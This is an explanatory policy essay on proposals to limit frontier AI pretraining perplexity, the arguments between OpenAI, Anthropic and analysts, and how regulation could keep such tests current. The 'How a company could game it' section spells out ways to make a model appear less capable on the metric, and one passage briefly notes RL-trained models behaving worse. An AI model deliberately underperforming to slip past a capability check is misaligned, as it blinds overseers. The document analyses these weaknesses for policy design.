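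A language model predicts text one fragment at a time, giving each possible next fragment a probability. Suppose that the four fragments that actually came next in a sentence had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The model's perplexity on them is

(1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/4)^(−1/4) = 256^(1/4) = 4.

On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely fragments. A better model that gave every correct fragment a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

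The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019. Its models' loss on private computer code kept out of training fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of about 2.7) to about 0.76 (about 2.1), the level at which they began solving open mathematical problems. Perplexity was thus a familiar measure that developers could adopt quickly. It also produces a single number, and no one yet has such a number for a model's good behavior.

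### What perplexity leaves out

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as a limit. Developers measure loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and carry out tasks.

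The evidence for this objection is strong. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) read OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have stopped the larger GPT-4.5, but it might have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

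Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a perplexity limit might slow progress. Using 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, Ivanov calculated that capability scores rose 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable reasoning models overall. If the same pattern held at the leading companies, a limit would cut the pace of progress by about half at most. The plausible range was wide, however, with 35 to 75 percent of the normal pace remaining. Companies under a limit would also have more reason to improve the later stage than the companies in Ivanov's data did.

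Kaplan considers this shift of effort dangerous in itself. Pretraining and reinforcement learning are partly substitutes, since either can make a model more capable. Anthropic already suspected that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks had contributed to the summer's break-ins. A limit that pushed developers toward reinforcement learning could produce models that are somewhat less capable but behave worse. No one has tested whether this would happen, and a company could respond by checking its training tasks more carefully, but the risk is a reason not to limit pretraining alone.

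### How a company could game it

A company could also manipulate its model's perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) and Ivanov both give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing Z because it assigns Z zero probability.

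An auditor would notice a missing letter. A quieter method could still be effective. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.76, and its developer trains it to give a probability of 1 in 10,000, instead of 1 in 2, to one correct fragment in every hundred. This adds

ln(5,000)/100 ≈ 0.085

to its loss, bringing it to about 0.85. That is more than a third of the distance back to GPT-3.5, although the model still predicts the other 99 fragments as well as before. The direction of the cheating is unusual. Companies normally want high scores on a benchmark, whereas a company near a perplexity limit would want its model to look worse than it is.

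Companies are also hard to compare because each now measures loss on its own private code, and models divide text into fragments differently. If one model treats a word as a single fragment and another splits it into three, their losses per fragment can differ even when both assign the word the same probability. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set. Ivanov corrected for the differences between fragments and got similar results on code, web pages and other text, so this part of the dispute looks solvable.

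Pachocki had acknowledged several of the weaknesses, including the difficulty of comparing companies and progress after pretraining. His proposal also mentioned other measurements, so Kaplan's objections are strongest against a limit that uses perplexity alone. The two companies agree on more than the exchange suggests. Both published figures that competitors could use, and both accept that developers need some way to hold back while safety research catches up.

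The proposals differ more on who would check. The Rupture Brief reports that neither OpenAI essay names an outside verifier, while Kaplan's reply suggests placing evaluators inside the companies. Larsen and colleagues support even a simple perplexity limit, but only if a reasonable third party judges it. They expect that auditors would have to read the training methods and data and try to draw out hidden abilities. That is close to a level 2 audit, so the apparently simple limit still requires the harder kind of evidence.

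In Pachocki's proposal, the milestone for understanding and monitoring AI behavior may matter more than the limit on capability, though it is harder to measure. The limit would give developers time to reach the milestone, but nobody has yet defined that milestone. If companies agreed on a precise perplexity limit and left the milestone vague, they could raise the limit whenever commercial pressure became strong enough and announce that their monitoring was now good enough.

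### Starting with duties that are easy to check

Larsen and colleagues argue that an incomplete standard is worth having because others can amend it. Obvious cheating would probably come to light, and regulators could then close the gap. They think this benefit probably outweighs the risk that a perplexity limit would crowd out better standards. The same argument supports requiring published frameworks, incident reports and basic protection for model weights now. Companies can comply within months, regulators can tell whether they have, and each requirement produces information that could be used to write a better rule later.

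Models could also become more capable before a strong law takes effect. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act draft the strongest of the three bills. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Ivanov cites a trend in which the best models gain 16.6 points a year on Epoch's capability index. At that rate they would gain about 25 points in 18 months, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4o and o3 if the two scales are comparable. A simple duty that started immediately could cover part of that period.

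This argument is convincing only if legislators replace the early duties. New York City kept its first formula and its exemption for years after critics described their faults. Companies that have built departments and bought software to meet a rule may also defend it against a better one. A law that relies on later revision needs to include a mechanism for it.

Existing laws contain a few useful provisions for keeping requirements current. The EU put its broad duties in the Act and the methods in a code, so the AI Office can encourage revisions to the methods without amending the Act. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions in the state's law every year. Those definitions cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a developer could build an equally capable model with about a ninth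 as many operations after two years. Without an update, the law would stop covering models as dangerous as those it was written for.

A federal law could go further by giving every required test a review date. By then, the regulator would have to publish what the test found, which incidents it missed and what evidence supported keeping it. If the regulator missed the date, the test could stay in force, but companies could replace it with a control that an independent assessor judged at least as good. This would put pressure on the regulator to review the test without leaving a gap in the law. The payment-card standard's customized approach allows similar substitutions.

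Each regular review would also give companies a chance to lobby for weaker tests, and a slow agency could miss every deadline, as NIST has with its security guidance for AI. To limit the effect of lobbying, the law could let the regulator replace a test method by itself but require a vote of Congress to lower the level of safety. Preventing delays requires money. A regulator with enough evaluators to run the tests would also have people who could tell when a test had stopped being useful.
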